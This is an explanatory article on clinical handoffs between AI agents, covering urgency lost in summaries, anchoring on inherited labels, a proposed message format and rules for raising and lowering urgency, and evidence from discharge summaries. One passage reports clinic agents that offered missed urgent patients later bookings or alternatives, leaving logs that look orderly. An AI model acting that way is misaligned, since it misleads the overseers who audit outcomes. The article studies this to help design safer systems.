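| A 300-character note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note written from the full record of every round | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents made no measurable difference. Fitting the record into a short note lowered performance, but rewriting notes from earlier notes lowered it more. Letting the writer consult the record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%, because it was also worse at summarising a full record.

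Better instructions did little to raise the score. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points, and 1.98 when he asked it to revise the inherited note. A longer note helped much more, raising the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, with no further gain at 3,000. Liu attributes this to some rules becoming visible only over several rounds. An agent that has seen only one round doesn't know which observations matter, so it leaves out ones the next agent would need to combine with its own.

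Handoffs can hide a slow deterioration in the same way. Suppose three agents in turn see systolic pressures of 112, 106 and 99, and each writes "blood pressure acceptable". Each summary is defensible, but none shows that the pressure is falling. An agent that writes its summary from the record can see all three readings.

Liu's result applies less directly to facts that don't have to be inferred. In games that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two rounds, the chain lost almost nothing. A single blood pressure reading doesn't have to be inferred either, and a program can copy it. The loss is more relevant to trends and to a diagnosis that is still being worked out.

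### How far this applies to patients

None of these experiments tested clinical triage. Sun and colleagues used office tasks, Wang and colleagues used workplace conversations, and Liu used games. No preprint seems to measure how much urgency is lost along a chain of clinical agents, though a clinical journal may have published such a study. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes a test that would check whether an agent recognises warning signs and whether its handoff contains the required information.

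*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) provides the closest clinical measurement. Its system detected 84.4% of clinical discrepancies when the detection step ran on its own, but 70.8% when that step depended on notes extracted by an earlier step. The extraction step lost the relevant detail in ten safety-critical scenarios. In one type of failure, it merged a statement about taking a medicine into a broader note on lifestyle and dropped the drug's name. For observations, a health record category that includes vital signs and laboratory results, detection fell from 82.1% to 57.1%, though there were only 28 such scenarios.

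Research on medical agents that discuss a case together gives some indirect support. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, automatically audited 14,400 such discussions. Agents left conflicts unresolved in 9.33% of cases and suppressed a correct minority view in favor of an incorrect consensus in 5.11%. That resembles the convergence Sun and colleagues deliberately produced, but these agents were answering medical questions, and the audit did not measure urgency.

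The signal of urgency can also weaken inside a single model before it writes anything. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could detect emergencies from a model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.999 on a Qwen model at the case description but 0.525 at the point of decision. On a much smaller model, it still scored 0.871 at the point of decision. These scores measure what the classifier could detect, which may differ from what the model used. They are another reason to let the triage agent reason in writing before it chooses an urgency level, although the experiment did not test this.

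Hospitals should therefore not use the percentages from offices and games in their risk estimates. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because clinical agents also summarise under length limits, work towards a plan and leave tasks to whoever comes next.

### A message format

The following format puts the stop condition first, much as I-PASS puts severity first. The order is a precaution. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, no blocker lost its force in the control that placed it before the plan. But that control also copied the blocker unchanged, so the order alone may not explain the result.

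| Field | What it contains | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| What must not happen | The forbidden action, the condition that lifts the ban, and what to do meanwhile | The agent proposes it; a nurse or doctor confirms it |
| Level | The urgency level, the name of its scale and the time of assignment | A program copies it from the triage record |
| Deadline | A clock time for the next step | A program calculates it from the hospital's rule |
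| Owner | A named person for the next step and for each pending result | A program takes the name from the staff rota; that person accepts |
| Supporting findings | Exact values and symptoms, each with its time and source | A program copies values; the agent adds symptoms |
| Trend | The worst and latest readings, with any treatment between them | A program copies readings; the agent describes the change |
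| Unknowns | Pending results, unanswered questions and conflicting accounts | A program lists pending tests; the agent adds the rest |

Exact values are worth the extra space. *AgentEHR* (2026), a system for working with patient records, includes a prompt for improving clinical summaries. Its example rules include keeping the exact figure for an abnormal vital sign instead of writing "abnormal", and linking the time a medicine was given to later changes in laboratory results. The equivalent for the 71-year-old is linking the fluids to the improvement in her blood pressure.

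Knowing the source of each finding lets the receiver judge how far to trust it. *StrokeGuard* (2026), a system that assesses possible strokes before the patient reaches hospital, stores every result with the kind of evidence behind it and a history of what happened during the assessment. It then builds the handoff from a fixed template, without having the language model reinterpret the results. A clinician can therefore tell an abnormality seen on video from one inferred from text after the video failed.

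When two sources disagree, the message should include both accounts. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) combined computer logs with a worker's own report, labelled the source of each fact and kept the conflicts visible. Their handovers contained substantially less misinformation than those from a language model that simply summarised the same material. The test covered 13 situations in a simulated task, and nobody tried to continue the work from the handovers.

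Bishop and colleagues also found that workers' reports contained a good deal of strategy that could not be found in the logs. The format should therefore leave room for a short prose comment, such as a nurse's remark that the patient looks worse than her numbers. Any length limit should apply only to that comment.

If every patient has a stop condition, nobody can go home without an extra review, and staff may start lifting the conditions without reading them. A hospital could reserve them for patients at levels 1 and 2 and those who score 3 on any single NEWS2 measurement, and let a nurse add one for anyone else. These suggested thresholds would need testing.

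### The 71-year-old's message, badly and well

A poor message from the triage agent to the diagnostic agent might read as follows.

> 71-year-old woman with a likely urinary infection. Brief low blood pressure in the ambulance, responded well to fluids and now stable. Some confusion, per daughter. Lactate pending, please follow up as appropriate. Should be suitable for oral antibiotics and home.

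This message mentions her age, the confusion, the low blood pressure, the fluids and the missing lactate, so it would do well on a checklist of topics, but its wording removes most of the urgency. "Brief" and "responded well" make a warning sign sound like a solved problem. "Some confusion" omits that the confusion is new, which is what puts her at level 2. "As appropriate" doesn't make anyone responsible for the lactate. The last sentence gives a plan to send her home, and the diagnostic agent may treat everything before it as background to that plan. The message also gives no level or deadline.

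A better message uses the fields. The doctor's name, monitoring interval and threshold for calling for help are invented, and a hospital would use its own.

| Field | Entry at 14:12 |
|---|---|
| What must not happen | Do not discharge her, lower her level or stop monitoring until a doctor has examined her, assessed the confusion and reviewed the lactate |
| Meanwhile | Repeat vital signs every 15 minutes; call the critical-care team if systolic pressure falls below 90 |
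| Level | Emergency Severity Index level 2, assigned at 14:10 |
| Deadline | A doctor sees her by 14:20 |
| Owner | Dr Hale, on duty until 20:00, for the examination and the lactate result |
| Supporting findings | Age 71; fever; new confusion since this morning, according to her daughter; 86/50 at 13:40, from the ambulance record |
| Trend | 86/50 before fluids, 112/68 at 14:10 after fluids; NEWS2 score 7, then 4; no later reading yet |
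| Unknowns | Lactate pending; source of infection not confirmed; whether her blood pressure will hold without more fluids |
| Comment | Possible sepsis. The improvement followed treatment and does not explain the confusion |

This version is longer, but a program can copy or calculate much of it. The survival arithmetic then applies mainly to the parts a model rewrites.

When the diagnostic agent later writes its own message, it should work from the record and change existing fields only if it has new evidence. For example, if Dr Hale lifts the ban on discharge at 17:30, the next message should keep the original condition and add her name, the time and the findings that satisfied it. Without that entry, the discharge agent could not tell whether a doctor had lifted the condition or an earlier agent had dropped it.

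## Receiving the case at the diagnostic agent

The diagnostic agent may not treat the 71-year-old as urgent even if the message about her is complete. It may take an earlier "urinary infection" as settled and attribute her confusion to it. Or it may record the confusion correctly and repeat it in its summary, but still fail to get a doctor to her by 14:20.

### Anchoring and diagnostic momentum

Anchoring means giving an early piece of information too much weight when judging what comes later. In the original psychology experiments, even a random number could pull people's estimates towards it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) lists a triage label and another clinician's first impression among the possible anchors in medicine. But a well-founded starting point, such as how common a disease is, can improve a judgement.

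Anchoring can happen to a single reader, whereas diagnostic momentum builds as a provisional diagnosis passes from one reader to the next. Kshatri gives "UTI in elderly patient" as an example of a label that can hide sepsis, a stroke or drug toxicity. He proposes that it is safer to write that the urine findings are present but the altered mental state may have several causes.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) is the largest study of anchoring in emergency departments. It examined 108,019 visits to 104 American veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Their breathlessness could come from the heart failure or from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, that entry mentioned heart failure,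 with or without the symptom.

Doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8% of the visits whose entry mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for age, pulse, earlier clots and other differences. The analysis also compared visits to the same doctor. When doctors did test, they did so 15.5 minutes later on average if the entry mentioned heart failure. They diagnosed an embolism during 0.08% of all visits with a heart failure entry and 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, however, the proportions with a diagnosed embolism were nearly equal, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Patients with a heart failure entry therefore did not seem to be at lower risk, and doctors most likely found some of these patients' clots later.

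The testing result is the firmer of the two. Only about 4,400 visits had the heart failure entry, so the 0.08% is based on a handful of diagnoses. Patients who blamed their heart failure may have told both the nurse and the doctor, in which case the typed entry was not the cause. Ly and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect anchoring to explain only a small part of all delayed diagnoses. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

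One recommendation for handoffs is to give the next doctor signs and symptoms before a specific diagnosis. The diagnostic agent should therefore receive "fever and new confusion" before "possible urinary infection".

### What an earlier answer does to a language model

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, used intensive-care records to test how an earlier opinion affects a language model's judgment of the same patient. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, an invented earlier estimate of the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and asked for its own estimate. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90%, with the patient's current data unchanged, raised the model's answer by 26 percentage points on average. When they asked instead about the need for drugs that raise blood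 pressure, the shift was 24 points.

The number here was arbitrary, so following it could only add noise. It would be reasonable to give a real colleague's estimate some weight, since the colleague may know something. Zeng and Zhang also gave each model its own earlier assessments as real patients' conditions changed. This made the estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, compared with assessing each moment without the earlier ones. The average error rose in all eight models.

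Those models were small, at 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B predicted ventilation barely better than chance. A model that interprets the evidence more accurately might be influenced less by an earlier answer, so these results don't reliably indicate how large the shift would be in a current frontier model.

Telling Qwen3-8B to assess the current evidence first reduced the influence of the earlier estimate by 1.4 points but did not make the model more accurate. Warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong slightly increased its average error. So if a prompt contains the triage label, an instruction to read the vital signs first may achieve little. Keeping the label out of the first prompt is safer.

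Patients can supply a misleading label too. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) describes simulated consultations in which the patient suggested a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Across the six models, 47% to 81% of the errors matched the patient's suggestion, compared with 33% expected by chance. All six models are now old, but their errors leaned toward the suggested diagnosis, much as one would expect when a wrong label is passed down a chain.

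### Anchors that remain without the label

An agent that can't see the label can still anchor on the patient's main complaint. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, progressively more of a triage conversation and asked for an Emergency Severity Index level each time. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger mistakes.

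The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a complete written record. They did worse at every stage when given the conversation instead, and adding more of it did not significantly improve their scores. Removing the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the scores from that point on, while removing later exchanges made almost no difference. The final scores returned to normal when the researchers moved the complaint to the end. The models seem to have relied on the complaint wherever it appeared, so putting the vital signs at the top of the page may not be enough.

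In a further test, the models and three clinicians could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information. Claude and GPT could also find it, picking out an average of 3.8 shared warning signs from the later part of each level-1 conversation, but the models' levels did not improve. Most of the conversations were synthetic. The main runs had extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on did not remove the problem.

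The same failure can occur in longer diagnostic work. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) includes a case in which a model kept to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of new results and never identified the main diagnosis, a relapsed bone-marrow disease. The case is one of a few selected examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

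The style in which a case is written can also change the diagnosis. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the case was in a clinician's voice, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when the same facts were retold in a culturally marked voice. Having the model rewrite the case before reasoning about it halved the loss of accuracy across such retellings. Forcing the facts into a fixed schema narrowed that gap equally well but lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. In a chain of agents, the rewritten case should accompany the original and never replace it.

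### Urgent facts without action

A model can identify a danger and still not respond to it, as ChatGPT Health's advice on breathing problems showed. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it discounted a slightly raised carbon dioxide level because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 responses in which it under-triaged an emergency.

The most detailed study of agents that hold urgent facts without acting on them, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), covers appointments rather than diagnoses. It simulates one morning at a fully booked outpatient clinic. Urgent patients phone in, each with a deadline. To fit one in, an agent has to cancel a routine appointment, give the slot to the urgent patient, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. The agent succeeds only if the urgent patient has a booking by the deadline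 and the displaced patient has a new one.

In the team version, each caller had a separate agent. The 17 to 52 agents shared a calendar and patient notes, and could message one another. In the coordinator version, a single agent took every call. The researchers built 12 medical situations and wrote each in two forms, for a total of 24 scenarios.

One situation involves Dennis Ashfold, an invented 77-year-old who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A dentist has given him metronidazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect dangerously, and his chart lists a blood test for the day he starts any such medicine. In the "assembled" form, he explains all this in one call at 08:00. In the "scattered" form, there are two calls, neither of which sounds urgent on its own. He rings only to move next week's test, and at 09:16 his daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions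 his antibiotic in passing.

The table gives the percentage of urgent patients for whom the agents succeeded.

| Model | Team, assembled | Coordinator, assembled | Team, scattered | Coordinator, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
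| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

Scattering the facts widened the GPT-5.6-sol team's gap from 4 points to 36. The Opus 5 team trailed its coordinator by 12 points even when each patient explained everything in one call, so scattered facts cannot be its main problem.

Paliskara and colleagues checked what the agents knew about the scattered patients who missed their deadlines. With Opus 5, the acting agent had every urgency fact by its last action in 57% of these cases, and at least one agent had them all by the end of the morning in 80%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 38% and 47%. The published counts imply that the acting agent had all the facts for about 69% of patients booked in time with Opus 5, and about 86% with Sonnet 5. Better information-sharing would therefore probably help Sonnet 5 a good deal and Opus 5 less.

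The agents usually offered these patients the wrong thing rather than nothing. In the scattered scenarios, Opus 5 booked 57% of the patients it missed for a later day, and Sonnet 5 gave 78% of those it missed an alternative such as a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. A log of such a morning would look orderly because most patients would have an outcome recorded. An auditor of a clinical chain should look for similar entries, such as "follow up with family doctor" where the record called for a review within the hour.

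### When messages made matters worse

Some teams of agents did better when their members could not message one another. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients without messaging and 69.5% with it. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6-terra did significantly better with messaging, but many of its agents in the teams without messaging had stopped responding to calls.

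The silent teams could still read and write the shared patient notes. Paliskara and colleagues do not establish why messaging did harm. It may have used up turns the agents needed for booking, since one of the researchers' later instructions was to book the patient before sending any message. For a chain of agents, the result supports putting findings in the shared notes rather than adding conversations between agents.

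Instructions helped far more. The most successful set required every agent to reread the chart and check both booked and free slots before closing a call from anyone who might need care that day. The agent then had to either book the patient or name the clinician who had decided the patient could wait. It also had to act on news about a patient even if another caller brought it, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

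Those teams beat their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%. But the coordinators never received the new instructions, so the comparison cannot show that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed coordinator. The researchers also wrote the rules for this clinic. The score counts only urgent patients and the people they displaced, so it would not show whether the agents had started giving same-day slots to callers who could wait.

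### How closely the clinic resembles a chain

In the clinic, each patient had a separate agent. The agents all worked at once and competed for calendar slots, and none handed a patient on to another. Part of the team's shortfall may also come from this competition, which does not arise when there is only one patient.

The scattered calls more closely resemble a chain of agents. An agent receives a fact that makes a patient urgent while it is working on something else, and it has to recognise which patient the fact concerns and act on it. The 71-year-old's lactate result could likewise arrive while the diagnostic agent is writing up her urine test. A hospital should not use the 70.2% and 84.6% figures in its risk estimate, but the instruction to act or name the clinician who decided otherwise would suit a diagnostic agent well.

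### A receiving procedure

Nobody seems to have tested a complete receiving procedure for clinical agents. The procedure below combines these findings with hospital practice. In the example, an earlier agent has wrongly put the 71-year-old at level 4 with the label "urinary infection".

| Step | What happens | For the 71-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Read the findings | A program fetches the original readings and symptoms, and withholds the inherited level and diagnosis | Age 71, fever, new confusion, 86/50 before fluids, 112/68 after, lactate pending |
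| Assign urgency | The agent chooses a level, and a program calculates NEWS2 separately | Level 2; NEWS2 score 7, then 4, with 3 points for confusion alone |
| Compare | A program reveals the inherited level and records any difference | Level 4 against level 2; level 2 applies for now |
| Read back | The agent states its next action, the deadline and what would change the plan | Dr Hale examines her by 14:20; no discharge plan while the confusion is unexplained |
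| Settle | A nurse or doctor sees both levels with the findings behind each | Dr Hale confirms level 2 and corrects the record |

The agent brings back the inherited level at the third step because it may reflect something missing from the record. For example, a nurse might have assigned level 1 because the patient looked grey. Waiting until then lets the agent first make one judgement that the level has not influenced.

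The diagnostic agent's judgement of urgency is less independent than it looks if the same model also made the earlier judgement. In Srirag and colleagues' experiment, the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, so agreement between two agents is weak evidence that both are right. The NEWS2 calculation is a better check, because the earlier judgement cannot influence a program that calculates the score.

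### Read-back between agents

Read-back needs a different form when the receiver is an agent, because a language model can repeat a message word for word without using any of it. Instead of repeating the message, the receiving agent should state what it will do, by when, and which finding would change its plan. A program can check the time and the names, and the sending agent or a nurse can check the rest.

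Read-back also tests whether the agent understood the message, not whether the message is true. An agent that correctly repeats "vitals stable" would pass even if the original record showed otherwise. The check therefore has to compare the agent's statement with that record as well.

We found no experiments on read-back between clinical agents. The closest evidence comes from another part of *Worse Together*, in which personal assistants worked together on a group food order or a booking. The agent that placed the order was supposed to respect one user's particular request. Other agents sent it the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but the request was in its context before the order went through in only 47% to 67%. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in their context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

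Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order while the agent had unread messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the check. Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3%, compared with 30.3%. When the researchers also added notes and required each person's agent to confirm its part of the order, the rates were 78.9% for Opus 5 and 72.0% for Sonnet 5, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

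A hospital could easily copy the first check. The program would reject a treatment or discharge plan while the agent has an unread result or message about that patient. If the lactate result arrives at 14:30 and the agent submits a plan at 14:31 without reading it, the program returns the plan. An agent can still read a result and ignore it, as the clinic agents ignored what they knew, so the read-back has to follow this check.

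### Settling a disagreement

In *Within the MDT Room*, Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians try a system in which several agents debated rare diseases. Seven said that conflicts between the agents were useful to know about but hard to detect. One pointed out that a dissenting doctor interrupts in a real meeting, whereas the system put opposing views in neighbouring paragraphs without flagging the conflict. Kuai and colleagues responded with a display that shows each conflict and the evidence on either side.

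If two urgency levels in a chain of agents differ, the record should keep both in a separate field, with the findings behind each, and the more urgent one should apply until a person decides. Letting the agents debate until they agree is riskier, because the audited medical discussions often settled on a wrong consensus. Voting has a similar weakness, because models that share an error will outvote the one that doesn't.

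### Rules for raising and lowering urgency

Under one rule, any agent may raise a patient's urgency at any time, but an agent may lower it only by stating new evidence. The rule keeps agents from gradually lowering the urgency just because each summary sounds a little calmer than the last. It also pushes urgency levels upwards, since a mistaken rise stays in place until someone finds a reason to undo it.

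Repeated reviews also add false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need urgent care and the triage agent misses 10 of them. Each later review catches half of the remaining missed patients, but also wrongly marks as urgent 5% of the patients who can wait and haven't already been marked. After two reviews, 7 or 8 of the missed patients have been found and about 88 others have been wrongly marked as urgent. A third review finds roughly one more missed patient and adds about 41 false alarms. This example assumes that the reviews make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the same model does them all.

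Each false alarm can displace another patient, just as every urgent booking in the clinic experiment took a slot from someone else.

Even without such a rule, language models may also be slow to lower their estimates. When Zeng and Zhang gave their model strongly worse breathing measurements, its estimate rose by 45 points on average, while matched improvements lowered it by only 26. Part of the difference arose because the estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some remained after they corrected for that. When the measurements changed only slightly, the model responded a little more to improvements than to worsening after the same correction.

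Zeng and Zhang also tried requiring evidence in both directions. Their program kept a history-based estimate only if the patient's measurements had clearly moved the same way as the estimate. Otherwise, it used the estimate made without the history. Of the changes that affected accuracy, 47% were harmful, down from 60%. But the program kept only 5.6% of the history-based estimates, and these were still no more accurate on average than estimates made without the history. Zeng and Zhang treat the result as a proof of concept.

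On balance, the one-way rule is worth having for dangerous findings, provided the agent must name a finding when it raises a level. The increase takes effect at once, but the first response should be a quick, simple check, such as a nurse repeating the vital signs within a few minutes. The hospital can then keep its scarce beds for patients whose danger the nurse confirms. It should also count how many increases clinicians reverse, and tighten the triggers if most increases are false.

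To lower a patient's urgency level, the agent must have new evidence that addresses every finding supporting that level. A correction counts as new evidence, such as when a blood pressure of 186 had been typed as 86. A normal reading soon after treatment counts only if it holds for a period that the hospital sets. Another agent's agreement does not count, and neither does a full department.

Suppose that at 15:10 the diagnostic agent proposes level 3 for the 71-year-old, because her blood pressure is 118/70 and "the confusion is probably longstanding". The agent has no new evidence for this, and her daughter has said that the confusion began that morning. The program rejects the change and leaves the question to Dr Hale. A note from her family doctor describing the same confusion a month earlier would be new evidence, but only about the confusion. The agent would still have to account for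 her low blood pressure before she received fluids and for the pending lactate result.

The level assigned on arrival should stay in the record unchanged, since the index was not designed for updates once a doctor has seen the patient. A second field can hold her current urgency, with the time and reason for each change. The discharge agent then receives the whole sequence and can tell whether her urgency fell because someone examined her or because a summary left out the danger.

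## Discharge and what remains urgent after it

While the 71-year-old is in the hospital, a nurse can notice that she looks worse, and any agent with access can reread her record. After she goes home, nobody measures her blood pressure. The last handoff goes to her, her daughter and her family doctor, none of whom can question the agents that prepared it. Whitehead, Williams and colleagues (2018) report in *Interventions to Improve Follow-Up of Laboratory Test Results Pending at Discharge* that hospital and primary care doctors communicate directly in 20% of admissions or fewer, so the family doctor relies mainly on the discharge summary.

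A summary also describes the illness in the past tense, as if it were over, which can make open questions look settled. Suppose the laboratory cannot use the woman's first blood sample and asks for another, so her lactate result is still pending at 16:40, when the discharge agent writes this draft.

> She came in with a urinary infection and was confused on arrival. Her blood pressure was low in the ambulance but recovered with fluids. We sent a lactate. She went home on oral antibiotics.

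"Was confused" suggests the confusion has gone, though nobody has recorded that. "We sent a lactate" is true, but a family doctor would reasonably assume that someone at the hospital had seen the result. A safer draft would open with the unresolved problems in the present tense: she is still confused, nobody knows why, and the lactate is pending.

### A pilot at Stanford

Hospitals have let language models draft parts of real discharge summaries, so there is more clinical evidence on discharge than on most agent handoffs. Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tried it for ten weeks in 2025 in a 24-bed unit. Every night it drafted each patient's "hospital course", the account of what happened during the stay. It wrote a first draft from the admission history and the latest note, revised it against the other notes in date order, and added citations, according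 to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The unit's 11 doctors received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them.

The system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and doctors used its text in 219 of them (57%). They gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented statements in 2. Some omissions concerned plans for stable chronic conditions. In others, the draft did not fully convey diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses, or it mentioned a detail without enough emphasis. Either fault can make a problem seem less urgent than it is.

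The doctors also judged what harm each summary could do if it went out unedited.

| Potential harm | Summaries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, but unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, and likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate, and likely | 1 |
| Severe | 0 |

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the moderate case. The draft recorded a patient's change from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed the nine-day treatment, and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided the summary posed no risk.

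These ratings are reassuring but come from a small and uneven sample. Doctors gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the ratings may leave out the worst drafts. Even a random sample of 100 with no severe cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The unit's patients were also less ill than many hospital patients, and the pilot had no comparison group.

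More importantly for a chain of agents, the reviewers were the doctors treating the patients. The researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" and did not alter immediate decisions. A family doctor who was never told the ambulance blood pressure cannot notice that it is missing. The pilot therefore supports using an agent to draft for the treating doctor, but offers little support for sending the agent's text straight to a patient.

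A draft can also point out something the doctor would have missed. April Liang, one of the researchers, found the summaries most helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted an anaemia that was not central to the stay but that the primary care team needed to know about.

MedAgentBrief wrote its drafts at midnight from doctors' notes, so a lactate result that arrived in the afternoon would not appear in that day's draft. It would reach the next one only if a doctor had mentioned it in a note.

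### Summaries by models and by doctors

Doctors also leave things out, so the fair comparison is with the summaries they write. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams, Subramanian and colleagues had 22 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, review both kinds for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which were which. Overall quality was similar, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for doctors. The model's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the doctors' summaries. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the model averaged 0.84 and the doctors 0.36. One of the model's summaries reached 4, the point at which permanent harm becomes possible, and none of the doctors' summaries did.

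*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and a GPT-4o tool built into the record system wrote the other, which was left unedited. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and both rejected nine of the model's and none of the doctors'.

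The model's and doctors' summaries did not differ in total quality score, but that total is a poor guide to urgency because it combines completeness, correctness and conciseness, so brevity can offset a missing fact. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204. Among the 20 least complete model summaries, 10 lacked part of the clinical course, 9 the management plan and 5 the diagnosis. The reviewers had no access to the full record, so they could have overlooked an error or omission that was in both versions. As at Stanford, the model received laboratory results and vital signs only through the notes.

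Human editing helps less than one might hope when the editor is in a hurry. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave trainee doctors in New York ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. The model's drafts needed less editing than the doctors' drafts, and senior doctors found them more complete after editing. But the senior doctors judged the edited doctor-written summary freer of false statements in 26% of comparisons, and the edited model-written one freer in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight.

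The New York tool, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had to summarise its own summaries to fit a long stay into its context. Small and colleagues report that this often put events in the wrong order. For the 71-year-old, a wrong order could turn "normal after fluids" into "normal, then given fluids". Models with longer contexts don't need this workaround, and the error rates in all these studies come from models that newer ones have replaced.

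Newer tools can still change how serious a finding sounds. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from 10 doctors on summaries of patients' charts. The doctors reported missing information more often than invented information, but one summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to "severe".

### Results that arrive after the patient has left

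Even an accurate discharge summary can become out of date when a laboratory reports a new result. Roy, Poon and colleagues (2005), in *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge*, followed 2,644 patients leaving two American academic hospitals. For 1,095 of them (41%), at least one result came back after discharge. A doctor reviewed the 2,033 late results and judged that 191 (9.4%) might require action.

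Roy and colleagues then asked the patients' doctors about these results and received answers on 105. The doctors had not known about 65 of them and agreed that 8 of those needed urgent action. If the 105 were typical, about one discharge in 180 produced an urgent result that the doctor didn't know about. That is a rough estimate from 2004, and the researchers could not tell whether any patient came to harm.

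Whitehead and colleagues describe a patient who went home from hospital with an antibiotic for a urinary infection. Two days later, the urine culture showed that the bacteria were resistant to the drug. Nobody at the hospital reviewed the result or forwarded it to the patient's doctor, and the patient returned 11 days after discharge with severe sepsis. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a child, who needed intensive care. A trainee had ordered the culture overnight, and the team that discharged the child didn't know it was pending.

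Part of the problem is that doctors often don't know who should follow up on a pending result. Krishnasamy and colleagues surveyed 25 senior hospital doctors and 25 trainees at an American children's hospital. Only three of the senior doctors and two of the trainees said this was always or often clear. Staff there took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as dealt with, and departmental averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days.

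Hospitals have tried adding a field for pending tests to the discharge template and emailing doctors when results arrive. In *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Follow-Up Test Results Pending at Discharge*, Darragh, Bodley and colleagues found six controlled studies of templates, three of which reported significantly better documentation. Two studies found that emails made doctors more aware of results. None of the nine studies in the review measured whether the change prevented harm from delayed follow-up.

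A randomised trial suggests that knowing about a result is not enough to ensure follow-up. In *The impact of automated notification on follow-up of actionable tests* (Dalal, Schaffer and Gershanik, 2018), doctors who received automatic emails documented a response to 60.7% of results that needed action, compared with 56.3% under usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. The emails did shorten the median time to a documented response from 14 days to 9. They also seemed to work better for patients whose family doctors belonged to the hospital's network, with responses to 70% of results compared with 50%.

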